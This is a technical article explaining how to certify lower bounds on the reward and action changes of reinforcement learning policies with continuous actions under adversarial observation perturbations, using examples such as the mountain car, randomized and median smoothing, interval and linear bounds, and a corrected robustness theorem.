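# Certifying the total reward of reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions

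## What a certificate for a policy promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for turning an observation into an action, and is usually a neural network. A policy can fail badly when sensor noise or deliberate tampering makes its observations slightly wrong. A certificate is a proved statement about how the policy will act, or how much reward it will collect, when its observations, actions or training data change within a stated limit.

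The idea comes from image classification, where a certificate guarantees that no sufficiently small change to a picture alters its label. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) describe its extension to reinforcement learning in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, and consider the problem substantially harder there. Unlike a classifier, which labels a picture once, a policy acts hundreds of times in a row, and each action affects what it observes next.

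### The decision process, with a car in a valley

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

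A standard small example is the mountain car, which Andrew Moore introduced in a 1990 thesis. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a page in the documentation of a widely used library of test environments, sets out a version with continuous actions. The state is the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. The action is a force, any real number from −1 to 1. At each step the car moves as follows:

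new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

new position = position + new velocity

The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the velocity in one step, and gravity on the steepest part of the slope takes away 0.0025. The car therefore cannot drive straight up and has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force from the total reward, and reaching the goal at position 0.45 adds 100. The episode ends at the goal or after 999 steps. In the discrete version, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the policy can only accelerate left, accelerate right, or do neither.

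The total reward of an episode is the sum

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the 100 points for reaching the goal count in full whenever they arrive. With γ = 0.99, the same 100 points at step 200 are worth about 13. Without discounting, a car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full force collects 90, a car that pushes at full force for all 999 steps and never arrives collects −99.9, and a car that does nothing collects 0.

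### Action certificates and reward certificates

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of certificate. One, the action certificate, guarantees that the policy π chooses the same action in a given state s despite any disturbance δ up to size ε, so that π(s + δ) = π(s). The largest ε for which this can be proved is the certified radius.

With discrete actions, it is natural to ask that the action stay the same. Suppose the policy accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving. At a velocity of 0.03, any error in the velocity reading smaller than 0.03 leaves the action unchanged. Now suppose the actions are continuous and the policy sets the force to the velocity divided by 0.07. An error of 0.001 in the reading changes the force by about 0.014. A smaller error changes it by less, but almost every error changes it. The exception is a policy whose output goes past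 the limit of ±1, since clipping the output to the limit can hide a small change. A useful action certificate for continuous control therefore has to bound the size of the change.

A policy can have a perfect action certificate and still be useless. A policy that outputs zero force for every observation has an unlimited certified radius at every state, but its car never leaves the valley. When the actions are discrete and the environment is deterministic, action certificates can also guarantee reward. If the certified radius exceeds the disturbance at every step of a run, the run and its reward stay the same. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the resulting certificate on total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. With continuous actions, the guarantee fails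 almost everywhere, because a slightly different force puts the car in a slightly different state, where the next force differs too.

A reward certificate is a number that the total reward cannot fall below, whichever allowed disturbance occurs. It does not guarantee that individual actions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the video game Pong, where the paddle's actions matter little while the ball is moving away. A reward certificate can still hold if those actions change. However, it covers only what the reward function measures. In the mountain car task, hitting the left-hand wall stops the car but carries no penalty, so a certificate on total reward does not guarantee that the car will avoid the wall.

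A reward certificate can also be true but useless. Every policy for the continuous mountain car collects at least −99.9, so proving that bound for a particular policy adds no information. A total reward of zero is a more demanding standard, since a policy that always does nothing achieves it however its observations are disturbed.

### Disturbances and budgets

Most work on certificates concerns disturbed observations, where the policy sees a false state but the true state is unchanged, as when a car's GPS reading is a few metres off. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this as a state-adversarial decision process, in which an adversary may replace each state s with any member of a permitted set B(s). Even a policy that doesn't use a neural network can be vulnerable. In *Robust Reinforcement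 Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world whose agent had an exact table of the best actions. An adversary repeatedly drove the agent into a trap by shifting the observed position one cell at a time.

A disturbance may also change the action after the policy has chosen it, as when a motor delivers less torque than the controller commanded. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, observe that disturbing the observations and disturbing the actions both amount to replacing the policy with a different one. An adversary who falsifies observations can only produce actions that the policy would take at some permitted nearby observation, but one who attacks the actions directly doesn't have this restriction. Disturbances to the training data are different because they occur before deployment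 and change the policy itself.

Every certificate needs a limit on the disturbance, and the limits come in several forms:

- A per-step budget e allows a disturbance of size up to e at every time step, with no saving from one step to another.
- An episode budget B limits the combined size of all the disturbances, usually the square root of the sum of their squared sizes (the l2 norm). The adversary may spend it evenly or all at once.
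- Random noise of known distribution, such as Gaussian sensor error, has no adversary behind it.
- For training data, the limit is often the number of altered records, each of which may then contain anything at all.

Per-step and episode budgets are easy to confuse, and their values are not directly comparable. A constant disturbance of size e over H steps has an episode size of e√H in the l2 norm, which is 31.6e over 1,000 steps. An adversary with an episode budget of B may use all of it on one step, so a certificate for a per-step budget of e covers every episode budget only up to e.

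A guarantee for an episode budget of 0.5 over 1,000 steps neither implies nor follows from a guarantee for a per-step budget of 0.05. Although the episode budget is ten times larger, it covers a constant disturbance of only 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016, per step, which is about a third of what the per-step budget allows. But the episode guarantee still holds against a single disturbance of 0.2, which exceeds the per-step budget.

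The episode budget needed to cover a given error at every step depends on the norm. Li and colleagues define the budget for any lp norm with p finite. In that norm, a constant disturbance over H steps grows by a factor of H^(1/p), which over 1,000 steps is 1,000 for p = 1 and 31.6 for p = 2. The size of an error also depends on the number of observed quantities. An error of e in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has an l2 size of 84e in a single step. Units matter too. In the mountain car, an error of 0.05 is under 3 per cent of the range of positions but more than a third of the range of velocities.

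A guarantee also depends on how much the adversary is assumed to know. Some guarantees assume that the disturbance depends only on the current state. Kumar and colleagues allow it to depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, so the adversary can wait for the moments that matter most.

### Mean, tail and worst case

Total reward varies from episode to episode, even without an adversary, because starting positions, the environment and sometimes the policy are random. A bound on total reward therefore has to apply to a specific feature of the distribution, such as its mean or a percentile. Suppose a policy for driving a car earns 90 in 95 per cent of episodes and −40 in the rest. Its mean reward is 83.5. Its 10th percentile is 90, the same as if it never failed. The mean of its worst tenth of episodes is 25, and its worst case is −40.

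According to Li and colleagues, most reward certificates concern the mean, while their method gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Wu and colleagues gave separate bounds for the mean, for a chosen percentile and for the lowest possible total. The appropriate bound depends on the application. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) contrast a warehouse robot, which may fail occasionally as long as it maintains its average throughput, with medical decisions, where a single failure may be unacceptable.

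How certain a proof is does not depend on which feature it bounds. Some methods compute an over-approximation, a set sure to contain every outcome that can occur, so their conclusions are certain if their assumptions hold. Others rely on samples and hold with a stated confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, someone who repeated the sampling and calculation many times would get a true bound at least 95 times in 100. This does not mean that 95 per cent of episodes meet the bound. The lowest-total bound of Wu and colleagues covers the worst episode, but it holds only with a stated confidence because the action radii it relies on come from random sampling.

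### A reward bound from repeated runs

With no adversary, one can get a reward guarantee simply by running the policy m times and recording the total reward of each run. Let F(x) be the true probability that an episode earns x or less, and F̂(x) the fraction of recorded runs that did. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the two differ by no more than

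ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2m) )

at every x at once. For 10,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), the margin ε is 0.0136. If 5 per cent of the recorded runs earned less than 80, the true share of such episodes is at most 6.4 per cent, at that confidence.

The same band gives a bound on the mean. The true distribution can have at most an extra fraction ε of its episodes below any given level. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore take the best ε of the recorded runs, replace their rewards by the lowest possible reward a, and average again. In symbols, with b the highest possible reward,

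mean ≥ a + ∫ₐᵇ max(0, 1 − F̂(x) − ε) dx.

For the continuous mountain car a is −99.9. If every recorded run earned 90, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence would be:

| Runs | Margin ε | Lower bound on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 81.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 87.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 89.7 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of joints on the robot or pixels in the image, so the bound requires as many runs for a humanoid as for the car. But the margin shrinks only tenfold for every hundredfold increase in runs, and it is loose for rare events. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1.36 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which applies when each run either succeeds or fails, lowers this to 0.03 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality can be used instead to bound the mean, and requires only the range of possible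 rewards and the average of the runs. No number of runs can rule out an outcome worse than any recorded so far.

The guarantee also depends on how the runs are generated. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, require that the simulator match reality exactly and that the runs be independent draws from the same distribution. They also warn against computing a bound for each of several policies and keeping the policy with the best bound. With 20 policies, and independent runs for each, the chance that at least one of the 95 per cent bounds is false can reach 64 per cent. Dividing α by 20 brings that chance back to at most 5 per cent, but raises the margin for 10,000 runs from 0.0136 to 0.0183.

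Common laboratory habits can also break the assumptions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of stopping once enough runs have gone well and testing a robot while the light changes at sunset. It recommends fixing the number of runs and the starting conditions in advance.

Random noise of known distribution fits into this scheme without any new theory: add the noise during the runs, and the bound covers it. An adversary does not fit, because it may choose disturbances that random sampling would almost never produce. One way to bridge the gap is to add noise on purpose. Given a policy π, the smoothed policy receives the observation o plus a fresh random vector at each step,

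π̄(o) = π(o + Δ), with Δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

that is, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noise protects total reward because it makes a small deliberate shift hard to tell from chance. The resulting formulas use Φ, the distribution function of the standard normal: Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. Thus Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(−1) = 0.159, and the inverse function Φ⁻¹ takes 0.159 back to −1.

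Any certificate obtained this way applies to the smoothed policy, not the original. The user has to deploy the noise along with the network and accept its effect on the clean reward, the total earned when nothing is disturbed.

### Why surviving known attacks is not a certificate

Developers often test a policy by attacking it, which means searching for a permitted disturbance that lowers its reward. Suppose the strongest attack tried so far lowers the car's mean reward from 90 to 60. The mean reward under the worst permitted disturbance is then at most 60, but the test cannot show how much lower it could be. A certificate gives a lower limit on this worst-case reward.

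Published attacks suggest that the gap can be large. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a robust training method and attacks that they considered strong. The next year, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the agent's losses. On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the older attack had left the agent with a positive reward less than a tenth of normal. The learned adversary made the agent walk backwards and collect a large negative reward. It also cut the reward of robustly trained agents. Sun and colleagues then reported an attack that was stronger still on a range of video games and simulated robots.

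Sun and colleagues also explain why the simpler attacks fell short. Those attacks choose each disturbance separately to spoil the current action, while a stronger adversary may allow good actions for a while so that it can lead the agent into a trap later. Sun and colleagues prove that step-by-step attacks can miss the worst case. A learned adversary can plan ahead, but its training is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

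Wu and colleagues found policies that scored equally under attack but had very different certified rewards. For some policies, the certified and attacked rewards were the same over a wide range of disturbance sizes, so the worst-case reward is known exactly in that range. More often there is a gap, and its cause can be hard to identify. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents, the agents did much better than the certificate guaranteed, and it was unclear whether the certificate was too loose or the attack too weak.

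## Bounding the action at a single state

Computing an action certificate is simplest when the policy chooses from a short list of actions.

### The certified radius for discrete actions

CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, applies to Q-learning. There a neural network estimates the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. This estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a), and the policy takes the action with the highest one. In an ordinary network a tiny change to s can alter the Q-values abruptly, so CROP replaces each of them with an average over noisy copies of the state:

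Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a), with Δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Let a₁ be the action with the highest average and a₂ the runner-up, and suppose that all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max. Rescaling the two averages to run from 0 to 1 gives

q₁ = (Q̃(s, a₁) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min),

and q₂ in the same way from a₂. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

No disturbance with an l2 size below r can change the action of the smoothed policy.

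The proof bounds how much an average over Gaussian noise can change when a disturbance δ shifts all the noisy copies. Among functions with values between 0 and 1, the most sensitive to this shift equals 0 on one side of a plane and 1 on the other. When the shift is perpendicular to the plane, Φ⁻¹ of that function's average changes by exactly ‖δ‖/σ, and no other function's changes by more. The disturbance can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(q₁) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(q₂) by at most the same amount. So q₂ can reach q₁ only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least as large as the original gap, Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂), which gives the formula.

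More noise does not always give a larger radius, because raising σ increases the factor in front but also brings the Q-values closer together, which shrinks the gap. Wu and colleagues could raise σ to 1.0 on the video game Freeway, while on Pong most agents needed a value between 0.01 and 0.03. On Pong the radius also rose and fell periodically, so some moments are much easier to certify than others.

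In practice a program estimates the averages from m noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of (V_max − V_min) × √(ln(1/α)/(2m)), which CROP subtracts from the estimate for a₁ and adds to the estimate for a₂. Since the margin and the rescaling both use the range of Q-values, the certified radius depends heavily on the range chosen. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give an example with averages of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1, 100 noisy copies and α = 0.05. The certified radius is 0.007 with a range of −10 to 10, and 0.086 with a range of −3.5 to 3.5. Exact averages would give 0.039 and 0.147, so the sampling margin removes more than four fifths of the radius with the wider range.

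Wu and colleagues estimate the range by running the policy and recording the highest and lowest Q-values. The published algorithm clips every Q-value to this range before averaging, so the certificate is valid for any range, provided that the deployed policy clips its Q-values too. Sun and colleagues object that CROP would overstate the radius if other states had more extreme values, but the clipping prevents this. A badly chosen range can still make the policy worse, because clipping erases the differences between values beyond the limits.

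Sun and colleagues avoid the range by counting how often each action has the highest Q-value across the noisy copies. The two largest shares replace q₁ and q₂. With 100 copies, their three agents had average radii between 0.05 and 0.10 on Pong, while two of the three agents they smoothed CROP's way had a radius of zero. The comparison is not quite fair to CROP, because Wu and colleagues ran it with 10,000 copies and Sun and colleagues had trained their own agents to cope with noise.

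For disturbances larger than r, CROP can no longer certify a single action, but it can still rule out most of them. Replacing the runner-up in the formula with the third-best action gives a larger radius, within which the policy must take one of its top two actions. Using the fourth-best action gives a radius for the top three, and so on.

### Why "unchanged" fails for continuous actions

Kumar and colleagues tested their reward certificate on a mountain car with continuous force. In describing that experiment, they wrote that earlier methods, which certify actions at individual states, "cannot be applied to continuous action state problems", citing the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

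This is essentially right for certificates of an unchanged action. CROP's formula requires a gap between the best action and the next best, but with continuous actions there is no next best, because other forces lie arbitrarily close to the chosen one. Averaging the actions over noise does not help either. The average of a bounded function over Gaussian noise is so smooth (analytic) that if it is constant on any small region, it is constant everywhere. A policy that averages its actions this way therefore has a certified radius of zero at every state, unless it always takes the same action.

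As a statement about all action certificates, however, the claim is wrong, and the paper it cites contains the counterexample. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues discuss PPO and DDPG, two common algorithms for training policies with continuous actions. They agree that one cannot certify an unchanged action there, and propose to certify an upper bound U on the change instead:

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every permitted observation ŝ.

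U is a proven bound on the action at a single state, and there are at least two practical ways to compute it. Kumar and colleagues wanted a guarantee on the total reward, which U alone does not provide.

### Intervals and linear bounds

One way is to push the whole set of permitted observations through the network at once. A typical policy network alternates between layers that compute weighted sums and an activation function such as relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. The simplest approach represents each quantity by an interval. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new interval is the weighted sum of the old centres, and its half-width is

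|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

where w₁, w₂, … are the weights and r₁, r₂, … the half-widths of the inputs. For relu, one applies the function to both ends. The intervals that come out at the last layer are an over-approximation of the possible actions.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

a = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂),

at the observation (1, 0), where a = 0. Suppose each input may be off by at most 0.1.

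1. The inputs lie in the intervals [0.9, 1.1] and [−0.1, 0.1].
2. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie in [0.8, 1.2].
3. These intervals are positive, so relu leaves them as they are.
4. The action lies between 0.8 − 1.2 and 1.2 − 0.8, or in [−0.4, 0.4].

The true range is only half as wide. The first unit reaches 1.2 only when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −0.1, and at that point the second unit equals 1.0, not its minimum of 0.8. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other.

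Linear bounds preserve the connection by expressing each unit as a formula in the original inputs. Both hidden units are positive throughout the permitted region, so relu has no effect and

a = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂.

Since x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the action lies in [−0.2, 0.2], which is the exact range.

The answer is no longer exact when a unit may be either positive or negative. Suppose the inputs may be off by 0.6. Each hidden sum z then lies in [−0.2, 2.2], and relu(z) has a kink inside that interval. No single line matches it, so the method encloses it between two lines. The lower line here is z itself. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from (−0.2, 0) to (2.2, 2.2), and has the formula 0.917z + 0.183. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

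a ≤ −0.083x₁ − 1.917x₂ + 0.183,

which is at most 1.3 over the permitted inputs. By symmetry a is at least −1.3. The exact range is [−1.2, 1.2], and intervals give [−2.2, 2.2].

According to Zhang and colleagues, interval bounds need the least computation, about twice that of running the network, but are very loose. The tightest methods can be orders of magnitude slower than running the network. They chose a compromise that uses intervals first and then traces linear bounds back from the output, which takes a few times the computation of running the network. They note that policy networks are usually small, which keeps this manageable.

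A policy with a loose bound is not necessarily fragile. Zhang and colleagues trained two agents to play Pong with an error of up to 1/255 in every pixel, and both kept a perfect score of 21 under the attacks the researchers tried. The bounds certified every action of the agent that had trained against the bounds, but none from the agent that had trained against simulated attacks. Pong's actions are discrete, but the same bounding technique produces U for continuous actions, so it should work far better on networks that have trained with it.

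### Median smoothing

The other way to compute a range does not require the network's weights. Sun and colleagues use it for S-PPO, a version of PPO that trains and runs with noisy observations. At each time step, a program makes many copies of the observation with random noise added, runs the network on each copy, and takes each motor's median action. The method and its proof come from earlier work by Chiang and colleagues on detecting objects in images.

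To see how it bounds the action, consider a single motor. Let y be a torque, and let q be the share of noisy actions at or below y when nothing disturbs the observation. A disturbance of l2 size e shifts the cloud of noisy copies. By the argument behind CROP's radius, it can raise this share to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + e/σ).

If y is chosen so that q = Φ(−e/σ), the share after the disturbance is at most Φ(0), or one half, so the median cannot fall below y. The same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper limit. The median action under attack therefore lies between the Φ(−e/σ) and Φ(e/σ) quantiles of the undisturbed noisy actions. If e is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

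For a linear policy, this range is exact. The mountain-car policy from before sets the force to the velocity divided by 0.07. If the velocity reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the force has a standard deviation of 0.143, and its 31st and 69th percentiles lie 0.071 below and above the median. A velocity error of 0.005, which is half of σ, changes the force by the same 0.071.

Averaging the noisy actions would also give a range, but a looser one, because a bound on the average depends on the full range of possible actions. For torques between −1 and 1 that average 0, a disturbance of σ/2 gives a bound of ±0.38, even if the noisy actions hardly differ. Percentiles give a tighter range in that case because they are close together when the noisy actions are similar.

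Clipping can keep the median unchanged, just as it can for a single action. Suppose the program clips each noisy action to the motor's limit of 1, and 80 per cent of them reach it. The median is then 1, and it stays at 1 for every disturbance smaller than 0.84σ, because up to that size the lower percentile is also at the limit. A controller that mostly pushes at full force could therefore have a positive certified radius at many states.

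As with CROP, the percentiles come from a finite sample. Sun and colleagues use 100 noisy copies with α = 0.05, which gives a margin of 0.122. They subtract it from 0.5 before computing the lower percentile and add it for the upper one. With their noise level of σ = 0.2, the ranges widen as follows:

| Disturbance e | Percentiles with exact medians | Percentiles with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31st and 69th | 21st and 79th |
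| 0.2 | 16th and 84th | 9th and 91st |
| 0.3 | 7th and 93rd | 3rd and 97th |

The 95 per cent confidence applies to one limit, for one motor, at one state. A robot with six motors has twelve limits, and the same confidence that they all hold together requires dividing α by 12. For e = 0.1, this only moves the percentiles from 21 and 79 to 18 and 82. The margin allows for sampling error in the median that the robot acts on, but not in the outer percentiles, which also come from a sample. A strict guarantee would therefore need somewhat wider limits.

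### Measured action ranges on Walker and Hopper

Sun and colleagues measured the ranges on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper. At each state they computed the upper and lower limits for all motors, took the l2 distance between the two sets of limits, and divided it by 2e, where e is the disturbance size. They averaged this ratio over 50 episodes and three disturbance sizes (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and called the result the action divergence. The ratio hardly depended on e, so multiplying the action divergence by 2e gives the approximate width of the range.

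For e = 0.2, the table compares S-PPO, which has noise during training, with policies that received noise only afterwards. The rows differ in the robust training method that Sun and colleagues combined with PPO. SGLD, WocaR and Radial add a robustness term to the training objective, while ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy against a learned adversary.

| Training method | Walker, S-PPO | Walker, noise added later | Hopper, S-PPO | Hopper, noise added later |
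|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| SGLD | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| WocaR | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Radial | 3.47 | 3.19 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| ATLA | 1.69 | 2.42 | 3.59 | 6.80 |
| PA-ATLA | 1.56 | 2.24 | 3.37 | 4.47 |

These widths are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the whole action space. Walker has six motors and Hopper has three, each with a torque between −1 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two actions is 2√6 ≈ 4.90 for Walker and 2√3 ≈ 3.46 for Hopper.

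The narrowest ranges are informative. For S-PPO with WocaR on Walker, a width of 0.45 spread evenly over the six motors is 0.18 per motor, about 9 per cent of each motor's full range. Both ATLA policies on Hopper have ranges wider than the action space, which is possible because the network's output can exceed the motor's limits. On average, those certificates rule out almost no actions at this disturbance size.

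Noise during training narrowed the range in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often by about half. The exception is Radial on Walker, though Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as general. Each entry comes from a single agent, the median of 15 training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Sun and colleagues point out that the policies with the narrowest ranges, SGLD and WocaR, were also more robust under attack than the others. This is less clear on Hopper alone, where the ATLA version of S-PPO, whose range was wider than the action space, kept a reward of at least 1,752 under all four attacks, compared with 1,053 for the WocaR version.

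### Network size and observation dimension

Interval bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper. For example, a layer that computes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. Two such layers rotate a square of possible inputs by 90 degrees and leave its size unchanged, but the intervals grow by a factor of √2 at each layer. They are therefore twice as wide as necessary after two layers and 32 times as wide after ten. Linear bounds remain exact as long as no relu unit's input can cross zero.

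Interval bounds also get looser as the network gets wider. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of n units each, all of which stay positive, and its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Its interval bounds are then too wide by a factor of about 2n/π, which is 41 for 64 units per layer and 163 for 256. Training changes the weights, and including the bounds in the training objective can shrink the factor considerably, so these figures show the trend rather than the factor for any particular robot.

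Linear bounds lose precision only at units that may cross zero. In the example with errors of 0.6, the upper line is 0.18 too high at the kink. A larger network has more such units, and later layers can magnify the gaps from earlier ones. A larger disturbance also lets more units cross zero, so a bound that is nearly exact for small sensor errors can be useless for large ones.

Median smoothing is indifferent to the network's size. The percentiles depend only on e/σ, and a deeper network merely makes each noisy copy slower to evaluate. Kumar and colleagues chose smoothing partly because its guarantees scale to high-dimensional problems, at least for fixed tasks such as classification. That is a fair description when the budget is an l2 size. It is less apt when every sensor may be wrong at once, because an error of 0.05 in each of N observed quantities has an l2 size of 0.05√N. Three robots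 from the experiments of Zhang and colleagues show the effect, with σ = 0.2 and exact percentiles:

| Robot | Observed quantities | l2 size of the error | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.21 | 15th and 85th |
| Ant | 111 | 0.53 | 0.4th and 99.6th |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.97 | 0.00006th and 99.99994th |

The range is still useful for Walker2d. For Ant, the program needs about 700 noisy copies to sample at least one action below the lower percentile with 95 per cent confidence. For Humanoid, it needs almost 5 million at every time step, and the resulting range would include nearly every action the noise could cause. Raising σ brings the percentiles closer to the median, but the robot must then act on noisier observations.

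The ranges are this wide because an l2 budget also covers disturbances the user may not care about. A budget of 0.97 for Humanoid allows an error of 0.97 in a single sensor, over 19 times the intended 0.05. In the two-input network, covering errors of 0.1 in both inputs requires an l2 budget of 0.141. Median smoothing then gives a range of about ±0.28, while linear bounds gave the exact range of ±0.2.

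The same trade-off applies to image observations. An error of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has an l2 size of 0.33, three times the largest average radius that Sun and colleagues obtained on Pong by counting votes. Zhang and colleagues still certified every action of their best Pong agent against such errors, using linear bounds. But a change of 0.10 in a single pixel falls within an l2 radius of 0.10 and outside the per-pixel certificate, because it is 26 times 1/255.

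## Turning an action bound into a reward bound

The reward a policy can lose depends on how far a permitted disturbance can move each action, how the environment responds to the wrong actions, and how many of them the adversary can cause in succession. A bound on the change in each action alone is therefore not enough to determine the loss.

### The adversary's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that in a state-adversarial decision process with a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary's actions are the false observations ŝ in the permitted set B(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

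Let Ṽ(s) be the lowest mean total reward, counted from state s, that an adversary can force. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that may follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees ŝ, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state s′, and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ directly affects only the policy's choice of action.

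With finitely many states, a program can solve this by setting every value to 0 and then repeatedly evaluating the right-hand side. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the error starts at 100 or less and drops below 0.01 after 917 sweeps. Subtracting 0.01 from the computed values then gives an almost exact reward certificate. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary sees only the current state, but an adversary with a memory can do no better in this kind of decision process, so the certificate covers that case too.

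The method has been applied to an environment with three states and at most 1 point per step. The policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always trick it into the wrong action. A policy that chooses actions at random ignores its observations, so the adversary can't fool it, and it keeps a value of 50 out of a possible 100.

The method needs a table of all states and exact transition probabilities. If each observed quantity takes 100 values, the table has 10,000 entries for the mountain car and 10³⁴ for the robot Walker2d, which has 17 quantities.

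### Theorem 5

Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a bound that needs no table. Their Theorem 5 uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let V(s) be the value without an adversary, and let D be the largest total variation distance, over all states s and permitted observations ŝ, between the policy's action distributions at s and at ŝ. Then at every state

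V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Values lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The theorem therefore improves on this limit only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01.

This large constant comes from comparing a run of the attacked policy with a run of the undisturbed one that uses the same random numbers. One can arrange the draws so that both choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D at each step, and the two runs are identical until they first choose different actions. The discount weights over an endless episode add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the discounted probability of a first difference is at most 100D. After that, the attacked run can lose at most the full range of 200, so the expected loss is at most 100D × 200 = 20,000D.

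This is slightly more than Theorem 5 allows, because the published constant contains an error. The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which adds the reward lost directly through different actions to the reward lost by reaching different states. Zhang and colleagues left out a division by 1 − γ in the first part. Restoring it gives α = 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)², or 20,000. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) repeats the omission in a version of the theorem that uses KL divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The 1 per cent error hardly matters in practice, but the corrected formula shows more clearly that the bound is informative only if D is below 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999.

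A better proof could not improve the result much. Consider an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and −1 per step from then on. A policy that never takes a wrong action has a value of 100. If an adversary can make it take one with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, its value falls to −0.5. Any theorem that uses only D, γ and the range of rewards must hold for this environment.

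Theorem 5 uses the largest distance over all states, including states that the policy never visits. Achiam and colleagues instead average over the states visited by one of the two policies, which here can be the undisturbed one. This average is enough because, in the side-by-side argument, the attacked run visits the same states as the undisturbed run until the two runs first differ. One can therefore refine Theorem 5 by running the policy without an adversary, bounding the distance at each state it visits, and averaging these bounds with the usual discounting.

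### Gaussian and deterministic policies

PPO trains a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution, with a neural network setting the mean. If a disturbance moves the mean by d and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, the distance is

D = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 ≈ 0.4 d/σ.

Setting D to 0.01 gives d = 0.025σ, so the mean action may move by about 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation before the guarantee becomes empty. For a motor whose torque has a standard deviation of 0.1, this limit is 0.0025. Zhang and colleagues give 0.8 d/σ in their Theorem 6 because they omit the factor of one half that their Theorem 5 relies on. Combining the two theorems as printed gives a limit of about 1.3 per cent, which is safe but twice as strict as necessary.

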